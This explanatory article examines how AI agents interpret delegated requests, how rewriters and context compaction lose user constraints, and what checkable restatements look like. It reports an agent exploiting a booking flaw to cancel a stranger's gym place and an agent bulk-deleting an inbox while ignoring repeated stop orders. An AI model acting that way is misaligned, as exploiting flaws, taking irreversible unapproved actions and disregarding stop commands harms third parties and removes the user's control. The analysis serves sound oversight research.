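# Checking how an AI agent has understood a delegated request

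## What an agent's interpretation is and why the user seldom sees it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, that let it act as well as answer questions. The person who hands it a task, the delegator, usually describes the task in a sentence or two, which never settles everything the work requires. The agent fills in the rest, such as which files to use, which of two people with the same name is meant, how much money to spend and what method to use. It then acts on the resulting interpretation, which the delegator may never see. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people make sure they have understood one another, and researchers on human-computer interaction have applied that work to machines, most recently to agents.

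### The gym-class case

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man who works in the AI industry, delegated his gym bookings to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. ABC News in Australia first reported the story in August, and later coverage included Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) and SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report. The agent first told Bird that it had found a way to book classes far beyond the gym's normal limit. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked about moving up. The agent replied that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had successfully cancelled the place of the person at the head of the list. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it wrote. Bird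 asked it to undo the change, but it could not, and the other member would have to rejoin at the back. The agent apologised, promised to do a "dry-run" instead of a live call next time, and said it would leave other people's places alone.

Nearly all of this rests on Bird's own account. He declined to talk to the BBC and has deleted the blog post that first described the episode, and the company behind the booking software would not discuss specifics. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* records much public scepticism because Bird's employer sells AI products. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page lists the event under 30 April 2026, with the word "reportedly" in its title. The case is a useful worked example, but it is poor evidence of how often such things happen.

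The outlets disagree on what Bird asked. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top of the list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, and Cyber Daily reports that he wanted it to look for a better slot. The first is a question, the second an order and the third a slightly different task. The difference hardly matters in a news story, but it determines whether an agent with a live connection to the booking system is being asked to answer or to act.

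### Five terms and three comparisons

The case has five parts that are easy to confuse. Bird's *intent* was what he wanted, including the limits he did not state. He wanted a better place in the queue and no harm to anyone else in it. His *request* was the words he typed. The agent's *interpretation* was the reading of those words that it acted on. A *restatement* is any account of its interpretation that an agent shows the delegator, whether a paraphrase, a plan, a question or a list. Bird reports no restatement before the cancellation, which he first learned of from a message afterwards. The *action* was the cancellation that the agent sent to the gym's software.

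Saying that an agent has an interpretation of a request does not imply that it understands as a person does. Similarly, *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) uses "common ground" to mean that a user and an agent are aligned for practical purposes, without suggesting that they share an inner life.

A request is underspecified when it leaves open something that changes which action is right. Most of what a request leaves open does not matter in this way. Bird, for example, would not have cared in what order the agent loaded the gym's web pages. Sometimes the gap is an ambiguous phrase, as when a user in an example from Bansal and colleagues asks for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many researchers may share. More often it is a limit that nobody thought to mention. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* points out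 that people assume an agent knows the unwritten rules around a request. Its writer now ends every prompt with a sentence that forbids exploiting flaws, altering other people's bookings and taking irreversible steps without asking. That sentence would probably have helped Bird, but the writer composed it after reading what had gone wrong, and an ordinary gym member has no reason to forbid something he does not know is possible. An agent given that sentence would also still have to judge which steps are irreversible. By Bird's account, his agent reported that it could not restore the other member only after he asked it to do so.

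At least three readings of Bird's request fit the story. The agent may have taken it as "find out whether the software allows this", as "move me up if an ordinary member could", or as "move me up however you can". Its message doesn't settle the matter, since "I tested this" suits a question about what is possible and "you've moved" suits an order. Commentators have also interpreted the case differently. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the agent read the goal literally, although a literal answer to "is it possible?" would have been yes or no. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on computer security, classifies the case as specification gaming, its term for a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who called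 the case a perfect example of the problem in an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu, said that agents "misconstrue context and then do the wrong thing". A better reading of the request would have spared the stranger if the agent misread Bird, but not if it understood the request and took the shortcut anyway.

With the five terms in hand, there are three comparisons to make, and they differ in who is able to make them.

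Only the delegator can judge whether the restatement matches his intent, because no file or log records the limits he left unsaid. Other people will guess right in crude cases, since hardly anyone would suppose that Bird wanted a stranger thrown off the list, but they cannot guess whether he would have taken a 6 a.m. class instead. The delegator could not have listed in advance everything he would object to, but he can recognise much of it when he sees it.

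Anyone with the records can check whether an agent's actions match its restatement of the request, without knowing what the delegator wanted. Bird's agent promised to leave other people's places alone, and the booking software's log of cancellations would show whether it kept that promise. If the restatement is precise enough, a program can do the checking.

Nobody can directly check whether an agent's restatement of a request matches its interpretation, because the interpretation is not a stored document that can be compared with the restatement. An agent can also give a sensible account of a task and then do something else. An observer can only infer the interpretation from behaviour, preferably over many cases, by varying the request or the situation and watching whether the account and the action change together. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper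 without experiments, similarly treats agency in general as something we infer from patterns of behaviour over time.

A single action is weak evidence of how an agent has interpreted a request. Bansal and colleagues asked the 2024 versions of Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT to find recent papers that cited a given paper. Copilot returned links to the paper itself, and ChatGPT returned two papers, although a few hundred had cited it. The researchers classify both results as misunderstandings of the goal. They may be right, but a system that had understood the request and searched badly could have returned the same two papers.

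Comparing the intent with the action is more direct, and Bird ended up doing this. But the comparison is possible only after the action, and by then the stranger had lost the place.

### When a restatement is checkable

A restatement is useful as a check only if it would have come out differently had the agent read the request differently. Suppose a request has two readings, *r*₁ and *r*₂. Language models vary their phrasing from one run to the next, so let *W*(*r*) be the set of all wordings the agent might give if it held reading *r*. A restatement *w* separates the two readings if it belongs to only one of *W*(*r*₁) and *W*(*r*₂). If *w* belongs to both, the delegator can't tell from it which reading the agent holds.

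A restatement is *checkable* if it distinguishes the right reading of the request from the wrong ones that matter, and if the delegator can spot the difference with acceptable effort.

A user might ask an agent to "clear out the old files" in a shared office folder. The agent could read this in any of the three ways in the left-hand column below.

| Reading | Paraphrase | List of affected files |
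|---|---|---|
| Delete whatever nobody has opened for two years | "I'll clear out the outdated files so the folder is easier to use." | Delete: lease-signed.pdf, tax-return-2019.pdf |
| Move finished projects to the archive | "I'll clear out the outdated files so the folder is easier to use." | Move to archive: spring-fair/, website-redesign/ |
| Delete drafts that have a newer version | "I'll clear out the outdated files so the folder is easier to use." | Delete: budget-v1.xlsx, budget-v2.xlsx |

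The paraphrase is true under all three readings, so a delegator who approves it has not chosen between them. The list differs in every row, and someone who sees a signed lease under "Delete" can stop the deletion without knowing how the agent defined "old".

A list of files can also fail to reveal a misunderstanding. Without the words "Delete" and "Move", a bare list of names would show which files the agent had picked but not what it was about to do with them. A restatement therefore only helps the delegator tell particular readings of the request apart, never all of them. A list of four thousand names would distinguish the readings, but nobody would read as far as the lease on page thirty. And if the agent is to repeat the job every month, a list can match the delegator's intention today by accident. The files that nobody has opened for two years may happen to be the same files as the superseded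 drafts, so that two different rules produce the same list now and different lists in the spring. For a standing instruction, the delegator needs to see the rule, stated with a date or a condition.

The same test applies to Bird's agent. "I'll see whether I can move you up the waitlist" would have been an honest restatement under all three readings of his request, so it would not have shown him which one the agent had adopted. "I'll cancel the first person's reservation and see whether the software accepts it" would have given him something to check. It would also have revealed the shortcut if the agent had understood Bird correctly but was taking one anyway, which is a reason to prefer restatements of steps to restatements of goals. The test also applies to reports after the event. If the agent had written only that Bird was now third in the queue, the report would have been true, but he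 would have had no reason to ask how he got there.

### How people check that they have understood one another

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) is the standard account of how people establish shared understanding. Two pianists playing a duet have to coordinate on content (the same piece by Mozart) and on process (entrances, tempo, loudness), and people in a conversation have to coordinate on both too. Both kinds of coordination depend on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the partners share and know that they share. Clark and Brennan call the process of building common ground "grounding", and stress that people have to update their common ground from moment to moment.

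*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) proposes a model in which a speaker describes something, and the two partners repair, expand or replace the description until both accept it, while keeping their joint effort as low as they can. They prefer the shortest exchange, in which the speaker offers a simple phrase and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation move on. Underspecification is therefore normal and mostly efficient. People leave things out because they can count on the other person to fill them in or to object.

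How much checking is enough depends on the consequences of a misunderstanding. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two men arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. If the connection is unreliable, they exchange more messages before treating the plan as settled, and one may telephone the other. They stop when each believes the other has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. What counts as "at acceptable cost" in the definition of checkable likewise depends on the purpose of the request. A delegator can reasonably accept the risk of a misread search for papers but want to see every line of a list of deletions.

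Some occupations use explicit checks of understanding instead of relying on conversational habit. In aviation, pilots read a controller's clearance back, and the controller listens for mistakes. In medicine, clinicians use teach-back, asking patients to explain in their own words what they will do at home. A read-back repeats the words, so it can reveal that a pilot misheard them but not that the pilot interpreted them differently from the controller. This matters less in aviation because controllers and pilots use standard phrases with narrow meanings. Teach-back can reveal how someone has interpreted ordinary language. For example, a patient who is told "two tablets a day" and answers "one with breakfast and one at bedtime" has ruled out several other readings, including taking both at once.

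An agent that repeats the request has done a read-back, but in a setting without standard phrases. An agent that paraphrases the request seems to have done a teach-back, but its paraphrase is weaker evidence of understanding than a patient's. A patient who can put an instruction into other words has probably had to work out what it means in practice, whereas a language model can fluently paraphrase almost any sentence, including one whose practical meaning it has not worked out. The patient's answer was valuable because it mentioned breakfast and bedtime, and an agent's restatement needs details of that kind.

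### Why agents make it harder

Bansal and colleagues built on Clark and Brennan to set out twelve problems of communication between people and agents. One of them, how users can verify that the agent has understood their goals, runs through all the others. Earlier voice assistants managed with little verification because they sent a request such as "set an alarm for 8 am tomorrow" to one of a small number of ready-made skills, and a misreading could do only what those skills could do. Planning researchers avoided the problem by writing goals in formal languages, which are precise but which few users would want to write. Today's agents accept much higher-level goals and work out the steps themselves.

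The requests, meanwhile, have stayed short, and extra detail does not always help. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to plan a business trip and gives the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times. The agent plans a holiday, with scenic multi-stop flights and a resort far from the meeting venue. Every detail the user supplied also fits the wrong reading, so a summary that repeated them would look reassuring without showing which reading the agent had chosen.

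Agents also work unattended for long periods. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that their defining feature is that they keep working after the person has walked away to shower or sleep. In conversation, a misunderstanding usually lasts only until the next remark, because listeners accept a phrase by continuing the conversation, and the speaker can hear what they say and correct it. An agent may continue by taking an action instead, such as cancelling a booking, before the user has a chance to correct it.

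An agent's interpretation also includes its choice of method. The Indian Express, in an article on the gym case, asks how much of the process a user hands over along with the task. Users may not think about this question because the errands are so ordinary. The newspaper cites a study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser from July to October 2025, in which people had the agent edit documents, search for products and manage account settings. Like booking a gym class, these errands don't seem to call for a discussion of which methods are allowed. The users were early adopters, so the mix of tasks may change.

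An agent's freedom to choose its method also limits what the user can learn from a restatement at the outset. Axios observes that in the recent incidents humans set the objective, while agents improvised the means and kept searching when they met a barrier. The question of which means are acceptable often arises only at the barrier. If the agent had described its plan to Bird beforehand, it might truthfully have said that it would use the gym's booking page. The interpretation that mattered was how far it could go once the class was full, and the agent formed that later, when nobody was asking for a restatement.

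Agents could make their interpretations easier to see by saying more and asking more, and ASD recommends that a person review and approve what they do. But Bansal and colleagues point out that an assistant that asks about tone, length and recipients before every routine email soon becomes more trouble than writing the email. The alternative they describe is for the agent to settle the question from context, for instance by choosing the Peter Clark who works in the user's own field or whom the user has cited before. This will usually be right, but it hides the interpretation, because the user gets a list of papers with no sign that the name was ambiguous. An agent therefore has to select which of its assumptions to show, and it cannot flag an assumption if it never identified an alternative reading.

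## Rewriting a request in explicit words

A conversation with an agent rarely reads like an instruction, because users greet the agent, change their minds and answer only some of its questions. Some developers therefore have a language model read the whole conversation and write out what the user wants as one self-contained request before the agent starts work. Later steps use this *rewrite* in place of the user's own words. Developers do this to get better results, but the rewrite also restates the request in a form the delegator could check, if the product displays it.

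### From conversation to plan

*RECAP* (2025), a paper from the research group Megagon Labs, describes a common arrangement in which a chat agent talks to the user, a planner breaks the task into sub-tasks and works out which must come first, and other agents carry them out. The rewriter works between the chat agent and the planner.

In one of the paper's examples, a user mentions Italian restaurants, the chat agent brings up pizza and pasta, and the user then decides to look for a Mexican restaurant instead. When the planner worked from the whole conversation, it treated pizza and pasta as the user's requests and kept the Italian goal. A rewriter has to find the user's latest goal, discard the one it replaced, separate what the user said from what the chat agent suggested, and keep any conditions that still apply. The paper gives "search for a Mexican restaurant" as the correct rewrite,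 so a planner that receives only the rewrite would not see the Italian goal or the chat agent's suggestions.

In another example, the user wants to book a flight from Denver to Seattle but only wants information about hotels. Working from the raw conversation, the planner went ahead and booked both. The correct rewrite uses "book" for the flight and "gather information" for the hotels, which specifies both what the agent should work on and how far it should go with each task.

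Because the planner sees only the rewritten request, it cannot recover details that the rewriter leaves out. Suppose a user asks for an Italian place near the station and then switches to Mexican food. The rewriter has to decide whether the new request should still include "near the station".

### Testing rewriters on difficult conversations

*RECAP* names four difficulties. The first is underspecification, as when someone has to cook for a party but can't say how many people are coming. The second is noise, where irrelevant talk surrounds the goal. The third is shifted intent, where the user changes the goal, for example from a birthday cake to chocolate chip cookies. The fourth is several goals in one conversation, though the paper treats this category loosely. Its short cooking example is a meal that should be healthy, tasty, quick and cheap, which looks more like one goal with four conditions.

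The researchers had two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, write 810 conversations of up to 20 messages. The conversations are spread evenly across five categories (the four difficulties and clear requests) and across five topics, such as flights and programming. In each conversation, the chat agent asks questions but never solves the task. People vetted every conversation and edited some. Because human judging is expensive, the main experiments use only 150 conversations.

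In the first comparison, the same planner, also GPT-4o, received text from three rewriters. The "dummy" rewriter passed the conversation on unchanged. The "basic" rewriter had only a one-line instruction to summarise it. The "advanced" rewriter was told to state the user's final goal in a single sentence, watch for changes of goal, filter out noise, add nothing new and make assumptions only if necessary.

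Three annotators on the lab's staff then read each conversation and two plans for it, without knowing which rewriter had produced each plan. They chose the better plan or declared a tie, and the majority decided. They judged whether a plan followed the user's latest goal, avoided invented or repeated steps, gave enough detail, covered the whole task and put the steps in a sensible order. The table compares plans from the advanced rewriter with those from the other two.

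| Type of conversation | Advanced rewriter's plan preferred | Tie | Other plan preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted intent | 50.0% | 45.2% | 4.8% |
| Several goals | 40.5% | 52.4% | 7.1% |
| Noisy | 31.0% | 57.1% | 11.9% |
| Clear request | 20.5% | 68.2% | 11.4% |
| Underspecified | 17.5% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| All | 31.9% | 59.5% | 8.6% |

The most common verdict was a tie, and the gains came mainly from conversations with something out of date or several things that needed separating. The percentages for shifted intent work out to 42 comparisons, of which the advanced rewriter won 21 and lost two. The basic summary won one and lost 21, which was worse than the unedited conversation, so a careless rewrite can be worse than no rewrite.

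Rewriting helped least with underspecified requests, as one would expect, because the missing detail is nowhere in the conversation and the rewriter can only guess it or leave it open. On these requests, the basic summary did slightly better than the advanced rewriter. The researchers attribute this to "fake intent shifts", in which the user seems to start a new request but is adding detail to the old one, and the advanced rewriter treats it as new. That may well happen, but the basic summary won eight of its 40 comparisons and the advanced rewriter won seven of its 40, a difference too small to need an explanation.

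The researchers also trained a rewriter on the annotators' choices. When annotators preferred one plan to another, training made the model more likely to produce rewrites like the one that led to the preferred plan. On 45 conversations held back for testing, the trained rewriter beat the advanced one 22 times, tied 13 times and lost 10 times. If the two rewriters were equally good, a split at least this uneven, leaving out ties, would occur about one time in twenty. The annotators also found these plans harder to tell apart. Pairs of annotators agreed 64% of the time on average, down from 75% in the earlier comparison.

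On the full dataset the advantage disappeared. The trained rewriter won 26.8% of comparisons and lost 28.7%, but this time the judge was a language model, which had matched the human majority on only 65% of its own test cases. Either the first result was partly luck or the automated judge was too crude to detect the difference. *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI Planning*, Megagon Labs' summary for developers, reports that training improves performance further and does not mention the second result. The evidence for using a carefully instructed rewriter instead of the raw conversation is much stronger than the evidence for using the trained one.

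Nobody carried out the plans in this study. In a smaller check, the researchers varied the planner and found that plans from Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini also changed with the wording of the input, but these models are now old, and newer planners may cope better with a messy conversation. The dialogues were also synthetic, so the annotators had no delegator to ask and judged what a user would have meant from the same words the rewriter had.

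### What a correct rewrite is worth

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured how rewriting instructions affects the finished work of computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an evaluator program checks the result of each task, for instance whether a spreadsheet contains the right row. Each agent tried every task three times with the original instruction and three times with a rewritten one.

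GPT-5 wrote the new instructions. It received the original instruction, a screenshot and the evaluator's code. It had to find details that the evaluator checked but the instruction left unclear, and add only those, in natural language, without turning the instruction into a procedure.

| Agent's model | Average success, original | Average success, rewritten | Solved in all three runs, original | Solved in all three runs, rewritten |
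|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

The rise in tasks solved all three times was statistically significant for GPT-5 and Claude but not for Kimi. Kimi's average number of successes per task did rise significantly.

These figures show how much a correct rewrite helps, but not how often an unaided rewriter would produce one, because this rewriter had the evaluator's code. One original instruction asked the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to an existing table, using Google Scholar. The rewrite supplied the file's location, the address of his profile, the six columns to fill and which version of each statistic to use, and success rose from 0% to 100%. A rewriter without the code could have found some of this in the file or on the web, but would have had to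 guess which details mattered.

Even with the code, the rewriter made mistakes. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand. Twenty had made the task impossible and five had made it too easy, in one case by including the address of the web page that the agent was supposed to find. The researchers looked for candidates by checking for large changes in the success of GPT-5 and Claude, two of the three models in the table. The reported gains therefore come from rewrites whose most visible failures had already been fixed by hand.

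A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent understood the user better. In one task, a user who needed a visa for Macau asked for five addresses of self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the evaluator had an error and accepted exactly three. The rewrite changed the number to three, matching the evaluator, and the agent went from failing every time to succeeding every time. The paper's analysis treats this as an improvement, even though a user who wanted five addresses would get only three.

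Some gaps appeared only during the work. In a separate condition, a simulated user with access to the evaluation details commented on each failed attempt, and the agent could retry up to five times. GPT-5 then solved 63.2% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 55.7% when it was told only that it had failed. One task was to make Times New Roman "the default font". The agent changed the default in the open document, and the simulated user replied that the setting should apply to the whole program. A rewriter could have clarified this at the start only if it had noticed that "default" had two meanings.

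### Visible and hidden rewrites in products

Image generators have rewritten their users' prompts for years. According to OpenAI's current guide to its image generation tool, a language model automatically revises the prompt to improve performance. In the guide's example, the original prompt is for an image of a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a warm, heartwarming style. The first change settles an ambiguity and the second adds a preference the user never expressed, but the revised prompt doesn't mark either as a change.

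Developers can read the revised prompt in a field returned with the image, after the tool has already used it. People using their apps see it only if the developers display it.

Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* describes a similar step for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model, on Microsoft's cloud service. The step applies safety and quality instructions to the user's prompt, aiming to produce more diverse and better images "while maintaining intent". This is easiest when users have no preference about what they left out. Microsoft warns that developers cannot switch the step off or customise it. It also warns that the same prompt may produce different rewrites, so users can't learn from experience exactly what the step will add.

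Some users did have preferences. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer who found an image beautiful but "too much" tried again with "Do not revise my prompt," but the system ignored the instruction.

Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a report, gives the user more control. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, ChatGPT first asks clarifying questions, and a model then combines the answers with the original request in a more detailed prompt for the research model. Developers who use the research model directly must add these steps themselves if they want them. OpenAI's help page for users, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes a proposed research plan that the user can review and change before the research begins. The user can also interrupt the research later to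 change its focus. The plan the user reviews may not be the same text as the detailed prompt.

The difference between the two kinds of product makes some sense. Someone who wanted the cat to wear the scarf will notice a mistake as soon as the picture arrives and can ask for another, so reading a paragraph before every picture would be a nuisance. A deep research task can take tens of minutes, and a report on the wrong question may look competent. When an agent cancels bookings, as in the gym case, a rewrite that the user can read only afterwards is too late to prevent a mistaken cancellation.

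If the planner works only from the rewrite, showing it in advance also lets the user change the planner's input by editing it. A separate summary can be accurate and still have no effect on what happens next. The planner must still interpret the rewrite. For example, "search for a Mexican restaurant" does not specify how far away the restaurant may be.

### Helping the planner and helping the delegator

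A short rewrite that settles a request's open questions helps the planner, but the delegator needs to see which questions the rewriter settled, and how, in order to check it. *RECAP* rewards rewrites only for helping the planner, since its annotators compared plans and never had to approve a rewrite. In the conversation about the birthday cake, the paper's model rewrite is "Prepare a batch of fresh chocolate chip cookies." This is a good instruction for a planner, but it omits the birthday, so the user can't tell whether the agent will bake for one person or for a party.

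Adding detail does not solve the problem, because a fluent rewrite gives the user's words and the model's guesses the same appearance. Suppose that the user in the restaurant conversation had first asked for an Italian place near the station on Friday, and had then said "actually, Mexican". The rewriter might produce "Find a Mexican restaurant near the station for two people on Friday evening." All of it is plausible, and a user in a hurry would probably approve it. The same rewrite with its sources marked would look like this:

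| Part of the rewrite | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Mexican restaurant | The user's latest message |
| Near the station, on Friday | The user's earlier request for an Italian restaurant; assumed still to apply |
| Two people, in the evening | Assumed; the user gave no number or time |
| Find a restaurant but do not book it | Assumed; the user did not mention booking |
| Left out: pizza and pasta | The chat agent's suggestion, which the user did not take up |

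The user can go straight to the three rows that contain assumptions. The last row is included because readers of an ordinary rewrite have to remember the conversation to notice what the rewrite leaves out. The marks could also help the planner. If no restaurant near the station has a table on Friday, a planner that can tell stated conditions from assumed ones can better judge what to raise with the user.

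The sample rewriting instructions in OpenAI's developer guide make a model's assumptions only partly visible. They require the model to include every detail the user gave, invent none, and state explicitly that a necessary but missing detail is open. A request for surfboard recommendations might thus become a brief with the line "I have no fixed budget", which a user with a limit of $400 could easily correct. But the instructions also require the model to write in the first person, as the user. If the model wrongly adds "I am a beginner", nothing in the brief would show the research model that the user never said so.

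A developer could make the marks more trustworthy by requiring the rewriter to quote the user for every part it attributes to them. Ordinary software could then check that the quoted words occur in the user's messages. In the restaurant conversation, this check would show that "pizza" and "pasta" were the chat agent's words. It would not settle whether "near the station" still applied after the change to Mexican food. The user did say those words, but only the user knows whether they were a condition on the Italian restaurant or on the whole evening.

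## How a rewrite comes to differ from what the user meant

A rewriter that quotes the user can show where each part of its rewrite came from, but even a rewrite made entirely of the user's words can misstate what the user wants. The rewriter may have lost, added or altered something, which is called *rewriting drift*, or the user may have changed their mind since the rewrite. Closer copying protects against drift but not against a change of mind, because a faithful copy of everything a user has said includes the parts they have taken back.

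### Four kinds of error

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a quiet hotel in Lyon for under €120. The rewrite "find a quiet hotel in Lyon" drops a constraint. "Find a quiet hotel in Lyon with breakfast for under €120" adds a requirement. "Book a quiet hotel in Lyon for under €120" replaces the goal with a similar one. If the user later says that the price no longer matters, a rewrite that still includes the limit keeps a withdrawn instruction. A reader who compares that rewrite only with the user's first message will miss the error.

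Additions need the closest look, because a rewriter can have good evidence for an addition and still be wrong. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in WeChat's short-video search. Its rewriter receives a query and the user's recent searches and viewing, and either makes the query more specific or leaves it alone. In one example, a user types "crepe cake" after recent searches for videos of people eating cake, and their older history contains recipe tutorials.

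| Possible rewrite | Does the user's history support it? | Does it fit what the user wants now? |
|---|---|---|
| Crepe cake eating videos | Yes | Yes |
| How to make crepe cake | Yes, through the old tutorials | No, it changes the task |
| Dairy-free crepe cake recipe | No, nothing suggests a dairy restriction | No |
| Crepe cake (left unchanged) | Nothing to support | It leaves the ambiguity in place |

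The researchers call the dairy-free recipe a hallucination and the plain recipe "intent drift". The plain recipe is harder to catch, because a program that checked the rewriter's sources would find real tutorials in the history and approve it. Only the user, or evidence of what the user did next, can show that the plain recipe answers a question from last month instead of the current one.

### What each measure misses

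On the 12,528 test queries that needed rewriting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rates of any system Ren and colleagues tested. It made unsupported additions in 0.78% of cases and supported but mistaken ones in 4.16%, compared with 2.43% and 5.36% for the researchers' own much smaller model. Yet the smaller model's rewrites matched what the user wanted in 84% of cases, and Gemini's in only 70%. Gemini had left almost a quarter of these queries unchanged, and an unchanged query contains no additions to count as errors. The researchers therefore warn that low error rates do not establish that a rewriter has recovered the user's intent.

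To find out what users wanted, the researchers looked for people who searched, clicked on nothing, typed a new query and then watched a video for more than ten seconds. They used several language models to filter out cases where the user seemed to have moved on to something else, and treated the new query in each remaining case as the standard. This is better evidence than an outsider's opinion because it comes from the user. Human reviewers usually have less evidence because, like the annotators in *RECAP*, they cannot ask the user. They can spot a missing price limit, but they can also agree with one another and be wrong. The language model that judged the rewrites matched human reviewers on 96.6% of 500 examples, which shows that it could stand in for them but doesn't show that either was right about what the user wanted.

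Automatic comparisons of wording need fewer resources. The strictest accepts only a rewrite identical to the user's next query, and would have scored the small model at 26% instead of 84%. *Embedding distance* is more tolerant. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content, and a program computes how far apart two lists are. Paraphrases correctly score well, but "delete these once I approve" and "delete these, I approve" are also close in wording and subject, and mistaking the first for the second could lead an agent to delete an inbox without approval. Ren and colleagues tried a simpler measure, the overlap in characters with the user's next query, as an extra reward in training. Overall accuracy fell from 70% to 47%, largely because the model began rewriting queries that it should have left alone.

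*Constraint-by-constraint comparison* breaks the request into separate conditions and looks for each one in the rewrite. This shows the delegator which conditions are missing, which no single similarity score can do. The checker also has to look for each part of the rewrite in the request, because a checklist drawn from the request cannot reveal something the rewriter added, such as breakfast. Neither check finds limits that the user meant but never stated.

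*Downstream success* measures whether the work turned out well, regardless of the wording. In a ten-day trial on WeChat, the new rewriter raised the click-through rate by about 3% compared with the old system, and users reworded their queries about 2% less often. But users can also click on an engaging video they weren't looking for, and an average can improve while particular requests go wrong. One user who wanted a certain city's education account typed "education account". The rewriter produced "Education Bureau video account" without the city, and the account disappeared from the top six results. With agents, success can hide a more serious problem, because an agent may finish the task after losing the rules about how to do it.

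### Losses over repeated rewrites

Small losses add up when one rewrite is the starting point for the next. Imagine a request with ten constraints that goes through three rewrites, each of which keeps each constraint with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all ten survive is

(0.98¹⁰)³ = 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

On average, 9.4 of the ten constraints would survive, so a constraint-by-constraint comparison would give a score of 94%, even though almost half of all requests would have lost at least one constraint. The 0.98 is invented for illustration, and real losses are unlikely to be independent.

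Agents rewrite their own instructions in this way during long jobs. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches the limit, the software around the model has a model summarise the work so far, discards the older text and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*, and a user may never learn that it has happened.

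In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked what such summaries lose. In one benchmark, an agent receives a program that it can run but not read, and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. The opening message contains three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and do not build the new program around the old one. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth.

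These losses do not follow the independent pattern. If every summary had lost a third of the remaining rules, less than 2% would have survived ten summaries, but about a third did. A rule that survives the first summary seems more likely to survive later ones. However, the experiment used only two programs, and runs long enough to reach a tenth summary may differ from the rest in other ways.

Meanwhile, the timing and frequency of compaction made little difference to the scores of the two models with the largest context windows that compacted regularly. Salle and colleagues explain that the goal in these benchmarks never changes and that the agent's work stays on disk, where it can reread it. The rules existed only in the discarded text. In real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they lost descriptions of what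 to build. Someone who judged compaction by the finished software would therefore mainly be checking what the summaries keep.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such instructions side constraints. Removing one leaves the goal intact but changes which actions are acceptable. They inserted constraints into sessions of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), had various programs compact the sessions, and asked another language model whether each constraint was still there. On average, 17% of the constraints remained.

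That figure probably exaggerates the problem in ordinary use. Many of the summarisers were fairly small models. The chat sessions also consisted of about 128 separate conversations joined end to end, so omitting a remark from the first one is somewhat excusable. But joining conversations cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, each followed by a single long coding session, and no summariser kept more than 28.6% of those. Retention was higher in shorter sessions, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set.

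Agents also hand work to other agents by writing a brief, which the receiving agent treats as its request. A brief resembles a summary, so it may plausibly lose similar information, but Salle and colleagues left the division of work among agents for future study, and their figures may not apply to briefs. The sending agent may still have the original request and could answer a question about it, whereas after a compaction, the agent that wrote the summary continues without the original.

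### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, was using OpenClaw, the agent in the gym case, to work through her email. She asked it to look at another inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his weblog and describes screenshots in which she asks at 6 p.m. what is going on, then tells the agent to stop three times over the next three minutes while it carries on. She had to run to the computer and shut it down.

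She blames compaction. She wrote that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it "triggered compaction", during which the agent "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to her. As Willison describes them, the screenshots show the commands and her attempts to stop them, but not the summary, which would settle whether compaction dropped the instruction.

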